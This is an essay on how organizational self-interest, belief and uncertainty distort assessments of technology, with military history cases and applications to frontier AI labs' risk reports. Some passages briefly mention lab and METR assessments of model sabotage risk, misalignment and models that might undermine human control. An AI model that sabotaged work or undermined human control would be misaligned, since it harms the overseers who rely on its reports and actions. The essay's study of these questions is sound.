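# How institutional self-interest distorts assessments of AI risk and AI capability

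## What it means for an organization to assess a technology

The organizations that know most about a technology are usually those that build it, use it or stand to lose work to it. Governments and the public depend on them to judge what it can do and how dangerous it is. Self-interest distorts that judgement when the organization would have judged differently with nothing to gain or lose.

An episode from the Cold War shows how hard that is to establish. In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies estimated how many launchers for intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The evidence they shared was very thin, with no direct information on the rate of production and no positively identified operational launching site. The Air Force's intelligence chief favoured a projection of 700 launchers, the head of the CIA one of 400, and the Army and Navy one of 200, according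 to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) is in a similar position when it rates the danger of its own model. The evidence allows several readings, and the company's revenue and standing depend partly on which one it adopts.

### Assessment and decision, capability and risk

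An assessment is a stated judgement of what a technology can do, how likely it is to cause harm, or when it will arrive. A decision is what someone then does about it, such as buying a weapon or releasing a model. The assessment alone does not determine the decision. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a lab's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. It still released the models, which is consistent with the new rating, since a company may think a somewhat higher risk worth taking. Similarly, an admiral may rate a new type of ship correctly and still spend the money on the old type.

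An outsider cannot infer a company's assessment of a model from its decision to withhold it, because that decision fits both a high estimate of danger and an ordinary commercial motive. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered an unreleased model, Model 2. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that the company might have held Model 2 back because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up rivals.

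Assessors also need to distinguish capability from risk. A capability is what a system can do under test. Risk also depends on who will use the system and for what, whether the safeguards hold, and how large the harm would be if they failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a capability assessment that measures how much public models can contribute to AI research. Anthropic based its Risk Report of February 2026 on both what its models could do and the measures it had in place against harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers can change the size of the risk, because whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

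A lab can gain from rating a model's capability high and its risk low at the same time. Customers and investors like to hear that a model is powerful, and regulators like to hear that it is safe. Both claims can be true if the safeguards are good, so outsiders would probably have the most trouble noticing bias in the lab's assessment of its safeguards.

### Two errors and who pays for them

An assessment that is too high harms different people than one that is too low. If the Air Force's projection of Soviet missiles had been too high, taxpayers would have paid for weapons they did not need, and the Soviet Union might have built more in response. If the Army's and Navy's projections had been too low, US bomber bases would have been exposed to attack. Under the Air Force's projection, Soviet planners could count on severely damaging most of those bases in an initial salvo by about mid-1961.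 The officers who signed the estimates would have borne only a small part of the harm in either case, though each shared in what his own service gained or lost.

If a lab rates the risk of its AI system too high, it bears the burden of a delayed release, extra safeguards and lost customers, and users go without a useful tool. If it rates the risk too low, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Overstating the system's capability misleads buyers and investors, while understating it leaves everyone unprepared, including the lab.

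A single outcome cannot refute an assessment that a risk is "very low", because the assessment is a statement of probability. An assessment can also reach the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It was persuaded by information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A study of distortion is therefore often better off judging an assessment by the evidence the assessors had than by the outcome.

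### What an organization can gain or lose

An organization's most basic stake in assessing a technology is its mission. An armed service that keeps a mission usually keeps the budget that goes with it. When the US service chiefs met at Key West in March 1948, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked them, "Who will do what with what?" The Air Force and the Navy were then fighting over strategic nuclear bombers, as Andrew Imbrie recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019).

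Imbrie expects military AI to raise the status of some occupations and lower that of others. He borrows a distinction between sustaining and disruptive technologies from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Sustaining technologies, such as software that sorts surveillance footage, leave the existing order mostly intact, while disruptive ones, such as autonomous systems for managing a battle, threaten it. The threat from disruptive technologies is called role threat, the prospect that a technology will take over or devalue the work on which an organization's standing, budget or careers depend. In Imbrie's account, these stakes matter less in a crisis, when presidents take charge, and more when career officials draft and carry out policy or divide scarce money. He thought AI would be left largely to such officials because few leaders understood it.

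For a company, the stakes are easier to tie to specific dates. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and the next day the launch of the roadshow for its initial public offering, the meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. A finding that either model was too dangerous to release would have been especially expensive then. Legal exposure can discourage both warnings and reassurances. A written warning may become evidence against the company if harm follows, and so may a written reassurance if investors or customers relied on it.

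An organization whose funding or reputation depends on finding dangers has reason to overstate them. Political scientists call this exaggeration threat inflation.

### Four sources of error

When an assessment is wrong in a direction that suits the people who made it, the crudest explanation is that they deliberately misstated what they knew. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reports that US agencies, with much better information than a year before, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States. It also notes that Soviet propaganda had cultivated an image of great missile strength. Soviet leaders presumably knew how many launchers they had. A private record that contradicts the public claim reveals this kind of misstatement.

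Motivated bias leaves no such record, because the person making the judgement believes it. The Air Force's 1960 estimate may be an example. Its intelligence chief inferred from Soviet doctrine, history and behaviour that Moscow would strive for military superiority, and nothing in his dissents suggests that he doubted it. His Army counterpart thought that much of the direct evidence pointed to a small force, and that setting it aside led to overestimates. Each officer's view suited his own service, but this is only a correlation across a handful of officers, who also differed in training and outlook. Isolating the effect of self-interest would require giving comparable experts the same evidence, arranging for them to gain from different answers, and seeing whether their sincere estimates diverge.

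Sometimes an organization hires people who already agree with it, and its stake changes nobody's judgement. Amodei writes that before he co-founded Anthropic he had to decide whether to work on AI at all, and that part of his answer was that builders' choices largely determine the risks. People who decided against it do not work at AI labs, so a lab misses their views when it surveys its own employees, as Anthropic did in the staff survey used for its February 2026 report. Timing separates this selection effect from motivated bias. Selected staff held their views before they were hired and should keep them after they leave, whereas a view produced by the stake should appear after a person gets the job or shares and fade once they no longer have them.

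An organization can make honest errors even when it has no stake in the result. Such errors are likely in this area because, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Some errors are purely clerical. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low". The error had made the company's own product look more dangerous. In the February report, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, which presumably had the opposite effect. Two errors are too few to prove anything, but over a long series, honest errors should fall on both sides, and organizations should correct the flattering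 ones as quickly as the embarrassing ones.

In real episodes, these sources occur together. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet Union appears to have flown the same ten heavy bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations at its 1955 "Aviation Day". A scare over a "bomber gap" followed in the United States. The Soviet organizers deliberately misled American analysts, who made an honest mistake, although an analyst whose service wanted more bombers may have been easier to fool.

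### Who assesses AI, and what they assess

Frontier labs have the main formal duty to assess their models, and they took it on voluntarily. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds for severe risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces the wording. Each company writes its own framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them, went through five versions between February and July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

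Safety teams inside the labs do much of the risk assessment. Their job is to find, measure and reduce the risks of their employer's models, and they may also check the company's conclusions. When Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of sabotage by its summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible, it also published an internal review and a separate one by METR, according to the post *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

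Outside evaluators such as METR have at least two tasks. One is to test models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. METR did this work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The other task is to review the lab's own reasoning, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms of that review let Anthropic veto publication, but it did not do so. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

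Outside review can recreate something like the situation of 1960, when two parties read the same file. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the lab that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the lab's early warning threshold. The public often cannot judge between such readings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

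Regulators tend to assess a company's conduct and paperwork before they assess a model. Lawmakers have begun to use the labs' frameworks in legislation, which leaves officials to judge whether a company has kept its own commitments. The 2025 review of twelve frameworks found many commitments too vague to verify. Some governments also run institutes that test models directly.

Armed forces assess their own systems and those of their adversaries. They test equipment before they field it, but in peacetime they cannot test it in the war they want it for. Carlton Haelig argues in *Contemporary American Military Innovation* that the success of the weapons the United States used against insurgents after 2001 was little evidence of how they would fare against a major power. Estimates of what an autonomous weapon would do in such a war rest on exercises and assumptions.

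### Military innovation studies

Much of the historical evidence on organizations that judge technologies affecting their own role comes from military innovation studies, the study of why armed forces adopt new ways of fighting or fail to. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, describes Barry Posen as the field's reputed father for *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compared British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) examined contests among the branches within a single service. In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed the field and sorted it into four schools, according to whether they gave priority to relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture. Research has grown quickly since, much of it on how troops adapted in Iraq and Afghanistan, and cultural explanations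 have come to dominate. Much of this work depended on access granted by the armed forces, which Griffin warns may not continue. The field usually studies decisions to adopt, so its cases bear on assessment only where the archives preserve what officers believed about a weapon as well as what they bought.

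## The view that organizations misjudge what threatens their role

### Essence, office and autonomy

Some scholars of military innovation think people misjudge new weapons mainly because of what they stand to gain or lose. Much of this interest view goes back to Morton Halperin, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings), he argued that the interests of government agencies and the people in them heavily influence foreign policy. Halperin called the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be its organizational essence. An agency's leaders fight hardest for the missions and capabilities that belong to this essence and are often indifferent to the others.

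According to *The Cultural Identity*, the US Air Force became a separate service in 1947 to deliver atomic weapons with one technology, the manned combat aircraft. An unmanned missile that could deliver the same weapons called the service's central purpose into question for officers who had built their careers on flying these aircraft. Officials tend to equate the national interest with the health of their own organization, so a pilot can sincerely believe that more bombers make the country safer.

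The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" applies the same idea to individuals, meaning that an official's position on an issue follows from the office he holds. The saying belongs to the study of bureaucratic politics. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) presents bureaucratic politics as a way to explain what governments do, alongside rational policy and organizational process. If the saying also holds for assessments, two officials who traded offices would eventually adopt each other's original estimates.

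Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond later objected that the early theories of bureaucratic politics had no model of hierarchy. The theories also assumed that presidents must bargain with their subordinates and that lower officials have more or better information, as War on the Rocks recounts. The assumption about information matters most for assessment, because a president who can check the evidence does not have to accept the Air Force's reading of it.

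In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen applied organization theory to armed forces. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, class him with the "institutionalists", who think that militaries look after their own budget, manpower and territory and try to reduce uncertainty. On this view, armed forces seldom innovate unless they have recently failed, have resources to spare, or are forced to by civilians.

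Lecture notes from a course that Posen taught at MIT, *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* (MIT OpenCourseWare), give several reasons. Nobody can prove the defenders of the old methods wrong in peacetime, because there is no reliable test. A combat officer, unlike a doctor, can sell his skill only to his own government, which gives him an unusually strong incentive to favour whatever increases his service's size, wealth and autonomy. The military habit of hiding plans from an enemy is also equally useful against civilians at home. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, for example, worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

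Some of this resistance is reasonable even from the country's point of view. An army about to go to war may be better off with a poor doctrine that everyone knows than with none. But an officer who makes that argument is also protecting his own position, and in Posen's account civilians often have to overrule him. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers pressed the air force, which preferred bombers, to build more fighters.

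In his comparison of the three interwar powers, Posen found balance-of-power theory, in which states respond to outside threats, more useful than organization theory. The two theories overlap, since a growing threat gives civilians a reason to intervene. Isaacson and colleagues studied innovation in the Israeli forces, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935. Their indicators of likely innovation included senior officers who championed new methods and career paths open to reformers. They listed recent failure only as a possible indicator and did not include civilian intervention. This is only weak evidence against Posen, because all three were cases of successful innovation and so show little about what blocks it.

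### From a stake to a written assessment

The view that self-interest distorts an organization's estimates has to explain how a stake in the outcome affects them. There are at least five ways this can happen, and they tend to arise in roughly the following order when a new technology appears.

The organization that will use a technology normally writes the requirements for it, and can base them on what its present equipment does well. An air force that required every combat drone to win a dogfight would reject one built to watch a road for a day, however useful. The people who write such requirements may be acting in good faith. The strategist Bernard Brodie, cited in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, held that officers accept improved weapons readily enough but have trouble seeing what the weapons imply for tactics and organization. For other technologies, it is hard to get any requirement written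 because they fall between two services. The notes give the example of the long-range patrol aircraft that the US Army's air forces flew in the Battle of the Atlantic, a naval campaign.

Whoever designs a test chooses the conditions and the measure of success. These choices can protect equipment already in service if the test is too easy, or lead to the rejection of new equipment if it is too hard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921), American naval target practice around the time of the 1898 war with Spain did not test the guns enough and was too easy to create a demand for better ones.

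Evidence also costs money, which the organization often controls. If it declines to pay for trials, the technology stays unproven, and opponents can cite the lack of proof. War on the Rocks reports that Michael Horowitz regards the US Navy's treatment of the X-47B, an experimental drone, as a prime example of bureaucratic politics. The Navy chose not to make it a program of record, which would have given it a regular place in the budget. The Navy may have had good reasons, but as a result it never learned how a squadron of X-47Bs would perform.

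Promotions determine who will be senior enough to sign the assessments. If missile officers rarely become generals, ambitious officers avoid missiles, and the generals who judge missiles will mostly have flown bombers. By the start of the 1960s, the Air Force's most senior officers preferred manned bombers to intercontinental missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Changing of the Guard*. A service can also use promotions to help a new technology. Haelig notes that the Air Force has since created two career fields for drone operations and an incentive programme for pilots who switch to drones.

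Finally, somebody has to interpret results that can be read in more than one way. In the Spanish-American War, American ships fired 9,500 shots at fairly close range and hit with only 121, according to the historian Elting Morison (*A Case Study of Innovation*, 1950). But the United States had won, so naval officers saw no need to improve their gunnery.

These effects accumulate, so an official with no stake in the outcome may later find one failed test and no field trials on record, and conclude in good faith that the technology does not work.

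### The Bureau of Ordnance tests a gun

Morison's main subject is a test that was taken as proof that a working method was impossible. Before 1898, a naval gunner estimated the range, set the barrel to the matching elevation, and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1899, five American ships took turns firing at an old lightship from 1,600 yards, for five minutes each. They scored two hits in total, both on the sails.

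The year before, a British captain, Percy Scott, noticed during gunnery practice in rough weather that one of his gunners was shooting better than the rest. The man was unconsciously working his elevating gear back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gear ratio so that every gunner could do this throughout the ship's roll, and remounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye. William Sims, a junior American officer, learned this method, called continuous-aim firing, from Scott in China in 1900. He tried it on his own ship, where his gun crews began to set remarkable records, and sent Washington thirteen reports on it over two years.

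At first nobody answered. After Sims adopted a harsher tone and sent copies to other officers, he got a reply from the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of gunnery equipment. The chief wrote that American equipment was generally as good as British, so the trouble must be with the gunners, whom the ships' officers were responsible for training. He also wrote that continuous-aim firing was impossible. In the bureau's experiments, five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not produce enough power to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

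The bureau had run those experiments on land, at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea, a heavy gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, which helps the crew. On land, the crew had to swing the gun's whole mass up and down. The bureau had therefore measured a real effect, but one with little bearing on the question. It also had better evidence available, because Scott's ships and some American ones were already using the method when the chief wrote his reply.

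Sims's opponents accused him of falsifying evidence. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. By 1905 continuous-aim firing was standard in the US Navy, according to the University of Houston. Around then, one gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target fifteen times in a minute, at the same range as in 1899.

Much of this fits the interest view. Sims was criticising gear that men in the bureaus had designed. His reform also made gunnery officers, whom their colleagues had taken lightly, some of the most powerful men on board, and promotion lists soon reflected it. And it took a civilian to settle the matter, as Posen would expect. But Morison attributes the opposition to honest disbelief in such dramatic claims as well as to the opponents' attachment to their own devices and to the Navy's existing way of life. He calls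 the experiments "ingeniously contrived", but cites nothing to show that anyone chose dry land to get a negative answer. It would help to know whether the bureau tested its own designs on land too, since that would make the error look more like habit.

Sims was not the only officer pressing for change. According to the 1921 U.S. Naval Institute article, the captain of the *Amphitrite* had sent the Bureau of Navigation recommendations for a uniform system in March 1900. *Who are those thin men, papa, with old clothes on?* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1909) disputes the claim that the good gunnery of the day was due wholly to Scott's system of training. The contrast between the scores of 1899 and 1905 probably overstates what continuous aim achieved on its own.

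Morison also compares ten American steel companies that took up the Bessemer process between 1864 and 1871. Nine imported English workmen who knew the process, while the tenth, Cambria, relied on Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine were ahead at first, but by the end of the 1870s Cambria had a commanding lead. The process kept changing, and the English workmen resented every change to the techniques they had mastered, while the farm boys adapted. The farm boys had neither standing in the old craft to lose nor old habits to break, so the comparison cannot show whether self-interest or belief explains the difference.

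### A model of a distorted report

A small model shows how a stake and the state of the evidence combine. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose an air force's analysts honestly estimate that an enemy has *x* missile launchers, and report *r*. The service gains *b* for every launcher in the report, perhaps in budget. It also pays a price for departing from the evidence, such as lost credibility, and this price grows with the square of the gap. The analysts choose *r* to maximize

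*b·r* − *k*(*r* − *x*)²

where *k* is the cost of departing from the evidence. Reporting one more launcher always gains them *b*, while the extra cost is about 2*k*(*r* − *x*) and rises as they exaggerate more. They do best where the two are equal, which gives

*r* = *x* + *b*/(2*k*)

Suppose the honest estimate is 50 and the gain per launcher is 30. If the evidence is good and others can check it, *k* might be 3, and the analysts report 50 + 30/6 = 55. If the evidence is thin, *k* might be 0.1, and they report 50 + 30/0.2 = 200. With the same stake and honest estimate, the exaggeration is thirty times as large in the second case because the penalty for exaggerating is much smaller.

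Distortion is therefore greater where evidence is thin. An organization that withholds money for tests benefits both by avoiding an unwelcome result and by keeping *k* low. The formula also works for underestimates. If a drone's honest score *x* is 50 out of 100, *k* is 0.5, and the service loses 30 for every point it reports (so *b* is −30), the service reports a score of 20.

The model covers only deliberate misreporting, whereas motivated bias would shift *x* itself. It also assumes a single audience, but an air force, for example, may want to alarm Congress about the enemy while also intimidating that enemy. A reader who knew *b* and *k* could subtract the distortion and recover *x*, but real readers have to guess at both. If they discount every report on principle, they will also discount the honest ones.

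### Predictions that can fail

An analyst who already knows how a case ended can easily find an interest that fits, but an interest that would fit any result explains nothing. A signed prediction guards against this by stating beforehand in which direction an assessor will err. The analyst names the role the organization wants to keep and the resource that depends on it, works out which assessment would serve them, and specifies a finding that would refute the prediction. The table shows these steps for an imaginary air force run by pilots.

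| | Judging its own drones | Judging an enemy's fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Flying combat missions | Flying combat missions |
| Resource | Pilots' posts and the aircraft budget | Pilots' posts and the aircraft budget |
| Assessment that serves them | Drones can do less than the evidence suggests | The enemy is stronger than the evidence suggests |
| Refuting finding | Pilots rate drones at least as high as comparable experts with no stake do | Pilots rate the enemy no higher than comparable experts with no stake do |

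The same interest thus leads the pilots to underestimate a rival technology and overestimate a danger. Around 1960, the real US Air Force may have underestimated its own missiles and overestimated the Soviet Union's.

Even honest estimates vary more widely when evidence is thin, so a large error is only weak evidence that self-interest distorted an organization's judgment. A consistent lean in its estimates is much stronger evidence if experts with no stake in the question do not share it.

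People who deal with the same technology can have opposite stakes in it, so the analyst also has to consider whose assessment is in question. In the US Defense Department, AI may seem to threaten a person's role and identity, "whether a human resources specialist or a pilot", according to CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department’s Adoption of AI* (2020). The interest view predicts that such people will underrate AI and that the companies selling it to the department will overrate it. CNAS reports that these companies over-promised and sometimes lied outright about what AI could do. The head of an office that exists to promote AI should also tend to overrate it. When Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan left the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020, he said that the country's future security depended on embracing AI throughout the department. He may have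 been right, but the interest view predicts that he would have said this even if he were wrong. CNAS also found that many people in the department knew little about how AI works, which could lead them to overrate or underrate it even if they had no stake in it.

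## The view that beliefs, habits and real uncertainty explain the errors

People also misjudge technologies when they gain nothing from the mistake. On the belief view, most errors in assessment come from shared beliefs, routines and real uncertainty, and would occur even if the assessors had no stake in the result. Its supporters also object to the interest view on logical grounds, since a determined analyst can find an interest behind any conclusion.

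### Rosen on change from within

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* argues that armed forces can change without a defeat or a push from civilians. In his peacetime cases, senior officers saw that the conditions of war were changing and developed "a new theory of victory", an account of how their side would win the next war. Their colleagues respected them because they had risen through the traditional branches. They created a career path that let young officers specialise in the new way of fighting and still reach high rank. Change took about a generation, because the young officers needed that long to become generals and admirals. Griffin describes the contest within the service in Rosen's account as an ideological struggle.

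Rosen's senior officers used promotions to share power with newcomers, whereas on the interest view a dominant group uses them to protect itself. Few would have done this if officials' views simply followed from the offices they held. But careers matter a great deal if young officers will not take up new work until someone protects their careers. Rosen also explains why new methods were adopted better than he explains how officers assessed them, since an officer who opposed a method may have thought it useless or may simply not have wanted it. The Naval War College's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (1994) tested earlier theories of innovation on new cases and found none better than the others.

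### Why American planners left out fire

Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) is probably the most detailed case for the belief view. Eden, a sociologist at Stanford, asked why American planners spent half a century estimating damage from nuclear weapons by counting blast but not fire.

The blast from a nuclear explosion crushes buildings, and its heat starts fires over a wider area. In Eden's example, a 300-kiloton bomb explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast wrecks the Pentagon and knocks down buildings nearby. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) reports that within tens of minutes, a single mass fire covers 40 to 65 square miles. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that such fires double the damage from modern weapons.

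Eden traces the omission to the Second World War, as Weick (2005) explains in a review of *Whole World on Fire*. American airmen preferred to aim at particular factories, so their analysts studied how much force it took to knock down a given building. After the war, the analysts treated atomic bombs as larger versions of the same weapon. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy, but it had nothing similar for fire. Nuclear testers even tried to stop buildings from burning so they could measure the blast better. Before a test in March 1953, they made a house highly fire-resistant, and photographs of the blast destroying it became famous.

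Eden calls an organization's settled way of defining problems and solutions an organizational frame. Planners working within the blast frame judged fire too unpredictable to study, so the research money went elsewhere and fire remained unpredictable. Bakich, in another review of *Whole World on Fire*, notes that such frames are especially hard to change when failing to change has no immediate consequences. The planners' error had none because nobody has fought a war that would have exposed it.

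Some of the uncertainty was real. Zimmerman (2005), in a hostile review of *Whole World on Fire*, points out that nobody had reliable calculations for mass fires until the 1980s. Zimmerman (2005) adds in *Book Review on Fire*, part of an exchange of letters in Physics Today, that nobody could run large experiments either after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The physicist Harold Brode then argued that a mass fire largely creates its own environment, so the weather matters less than planners had supposed. In 1983 he and Richard Small wrote that predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as those for blast. Brode also expressed his results as vulnerability numbers. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the staff that planned nuclear targets, who said "Fire is gravy," nevertheless cancelled the research in the early 1990s.

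Eden (2005) says that she argues "vigorously" against self-interest as the explanation. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suggested that planners might have left out fire to keep nuclear war acceptable to themselves and the public. Eden (2006) replied in *Response to My Critics* that she had found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military, and no fear that the details of their calculations would get out. Brode (2005), who had spent decades studying blast for the government, also doubts that anyone intended the omission. He recalls that civil engineers helped develop the early targeting methods and that no comparable fire experts took part.

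The same facts can still support the interest view. If each bomb seems to do less damage, planners can ask for more bombs, and according to the summary of Eden's article *City on Fire* (2004), the omission allowed them to do so. Some people outside the Air Force noticed the problem. In November 1960, the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told President Eisenhower that the planners had counted only blast. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that this inflated the number of weapons required, and the Navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, expected many firestorms. Burke had his own stake, since he saw the new planning staff as an Air Force bid for power, but Kistiakowsky was a Harvard chemist with no service to defend. In 1957, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission had written that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" a study questioning the neglect of effects other than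 blast, and destroyed all copies.

Other documents in Burr's collection support Eden's explanation. State Department officials had no stake in buying bombs, but they also overlooked fire and measured destruction by blast when they briefed their superiors in 1957. Analysts at RAND, the Air Force's own research arm, did consider fire. They had warned in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm out to four miles.

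Eden explains persuasively how the omission began, but less persuasively why it survived the objections of 1960, when a stake in a large arsenal may have made them easier to dismiss. She acknowledges that she treated the physics as settled although others disputed it, and that she did not study British or Soviet planners in depth. A British comparison would be especially useful because Britain had far fewer bombs and wanted them to deter the Soviet Union, so it had good reason to count everything they could destroy. If British planners also left out fire, habit would be the more likely explanation.

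### A test on the US Navy's budgets

Edward Rhodes looked for self-interest in a long series of budgets. US naval officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, surface sailors and submariners, and the chief of naval operations, the service's top officer, comes from one of them. Insiders had long said that the chief's union influenced what the Navy bought. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, chose the case because self-interest should be easy to find there. For fiscal years 1956 to 1988, he modelled the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft, roughly as follows:

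share = *a* + *b*₁·aviator + *b*₂·submariner + *b*₃·war + *b*₄·time

Here "aviator" is 1 in years when the chief was an aviator and 0 otherwise, and "submariner" and "war" work the same way. The number *b*₁ is the difference an aviator makes compared with a surface sailor, after allowing for war and any long-run trend. If chiefs favour their own union, *b*₁ should be positive.

Rhodes found no statistically significant effect of the chief's union. The only significant result was a long decline in the share going to aircraft. He also examined the tonnage of new ships and the make-up of the fleet, and again found no sign that chiefs favoured their own union. If anything, chiefs who were submariners seemed to build fewer submarines.

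One of the chiefs, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected his three predecessors' overemphasis on aviation. But aircraft received an average of 34.5% of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5% under those predecessors, a difference well within the range of chance. Under his immediate predecessor, an aviator, the figure was only 31.6%. Even an insider's testimony that self-interest drove a decision may therefore be wrong. Rhodes could explain changes in the fleet better by the prevailing ideas about naval war than by self-interest. One such idea was Alfred Thayer Mahan's image of great battle fleets fighting for control of the sea.

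The test has several limits. It covers 33 budgets but only about ten chiefs, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Submariners became chief only after the retirement of Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful champion of nuclear submarines, and his absence may have hidden their influence. Civilian leaders also seem to have sometimes favoured moderates for the post. All three unions gain from a large Navy, so the test cannot show whether the Navy as a whole exaggerates the need for ships.

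Rhodes also measured purchases, so the study may have missed bias in the assessments behind them. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that bureaucratic politics best explains how mid-level career officials behave and formulate options. If so, self-interest may affect the estimates that reach a chief more than the budget he approves.

### The odds of losing a space shuttle

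The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. In the cold, a rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

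Before the Challenger accident, NASA could not tell from the shuttle's record whether its engineers' or its managers' estimate of the risk was right. The chance of completing the first 24 missions safely was 79% on the engineers' figure of 1 loss in 100 missions, and almost 100% on the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The loss of Challenger on the 25th mission favoured the engineers' estimate, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 missions was about 22% on their figure and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

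Feynman thought that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He offered two possible reasons without choosing between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their own estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Feynman also described how NASA managers treated damage to the O-rings as evidence of safety. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and NASA concluded that it had a safety factor of three. He objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that something was wrong.

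The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance and made it the centre of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied the damage and concluded that the joint was still safe, and the shuttle flew again without an accident. When somewhat worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Over several years, engineers as well as managers came to regard erosion as normal.

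The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The engineers' data were weak, since O-rings had also been damaged on a flight launched at 75°F. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's rules for technical arguments and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

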